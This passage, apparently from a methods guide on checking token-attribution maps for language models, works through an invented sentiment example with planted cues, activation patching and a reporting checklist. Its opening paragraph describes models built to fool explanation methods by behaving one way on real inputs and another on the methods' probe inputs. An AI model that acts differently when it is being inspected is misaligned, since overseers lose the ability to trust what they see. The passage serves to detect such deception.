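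Such a model could pass several checks. Its scores can still add up to the correct total, and randomizing its weights would destroy the façade, so the map would change as it should. Replacing the first word would reveal the problem, because the prediction would hardly change. The replacement should be fluent, though, because a model could behave differently when words are blanked out. Sarpong and Commey describe similar attacks on LIME and SHAP, in which a model makes discriminatory predictions on real data but not on the unnatural inputs that those methods create.

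### Planting a cue with a known answer

The next check is to fine-tune a copy of the model, or a similar one, so that an invented word decides the label, and then compute maps with exactly the same output, baseline, steps and token scores as before. If the invented word often fails to rank first, the procedure is unreliable for this kind of model. The planted-word tests on BERT worked this way.

The first check is whether the model has learned the intended rule. In Achara and colleagues' artificial medical questions, the diagnostic test named first always pointed to the correct answer, so a model could get the answer right without reading the test results. They built a second dataset without this shortcut and set a limit of 0.20 on the error in the model's probabilities. The error was about 0.12 on the training questions but 0.43 on questions with new wording, so they didn't compute any attributions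 for that dataset. This was the right decision, because a map can't be checked against a rule the model hasn't learned.

In the invented example, the word "zorp" decides the label in a fine-tuned copy of the model. Every review ends in a full stop, so the full stop can't distinguish positive reviews from negative ones. Integrated gradients ranks "zorp" first in 64 of 100 test reviews and the full stop first in 29. With these settings, it tends to give full stops too much credit. The result might not carry over to natural clues, which are often spread over several words.

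### Checking claims about the inside of the model

Activation patching takes only a few runs, but it comes last because it is needed only for claims about where the model keeps information. A full stop can fail every test of whether it matters as an input while the activations at its position still carry the meaning of the sentence, as those at the indents and line breaks did in the moral disputes experiment.

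To test this, run the model on "Thin plot, but I hated it. Sentiment:", which gives an output of −4.0. Copy the activation at the full stop from a middle layer of this run into the same layer of the original run. The original output falls from 5.0 to 1.4, which is 40% of the distance to −4.0. As a control, patching "it" instead lowers the output only to 4.7. The control position has to come after the word that differs, because in a left-to-right model everything before that word has identical activations in both runs, so patching there would have no effect.

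Swapping in an activation from "Thin plot, but I adored it." should make little difference, and in the example the output stays at 4.9. The swap therefore changes the answer only when the sentiment changes, which is evidence that the position stores sentiment and isn't just an attention sink.

The full stop didn't drive the answer as an input, since any other punctuation mark would have done as well. But the model does pass some of the sentiment through the position where the sentence ends. That patching result doesn't justify the full stop's embedding score of 1.5. The checks don't show exactly where the 1.5 came from, but they do show that it shouldn't count as evidence that the full stop drove the answer.

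### What to report

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for attribution studies. It covers the model and the output, the features and how the heatmap displays them, the baseline, the meaning of a missing feature, and the path and number of steps. It also includes the axioms the method satisfies, the numerical error and random seeds, a randomisation test, measures of faithfulness and stability, and any known weaknesses that apply. In their image classifier example, they use 200 steps and report an error below 1% compared with 2,000 steps.

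Naming the software isn't enough, because Captum defaults to 50 steps and a baseline of zeros. "We used integrated gradients from Captum" may therefore hide a zero baseline that nobody chose deliberately. If a reference text was cut or padded, Achara and colleagues recommend reporting the model's output for both the original and the prepared version.

For language models, a report should also state which tokens the baseline kept, how the researcher reduced each vector to a score, and what happened when they replaced the tokens named in the conclusion. It should include the checks that the map failed and explain how the researcher chose the prompts, since one striking heatmap may be the oddest of hundreds. The report for the invented review could be as short as this:

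| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Output | Logit of "positive" minus logit of "negative"; 5.0 at the prompt, 1.0 at the baseline |
| Token score | Signed sum over the embedding |
| Baseline | Zero vectors for the review; "Sentiment:" kept |
| Integration | Right endpoints, 400 steps; no score changed at 800 |
| Completeness gap | 0.0 of 4.0 |
| Ranks with three baselines | Full stop 1, 2, 4; "loved" 2, 1, 1 |
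| Noise floor | Of 19 tokens without effect, 2 scored at least 1.5 |
| Effect of replacement | Full stop 0.1; "loved" 3.6 |
| Random weights | Passed; full stop first in 3 of 20 copies |
| Planted cue | Cue first in 64 of 100 reviews, full stop first in 29 |
| Patching at the full stop | Output moved 40% of the way to that of the negative review |
| Conclusion | "Loved" drove the answer; the full stop did not, though its position carries some of the sentiment |
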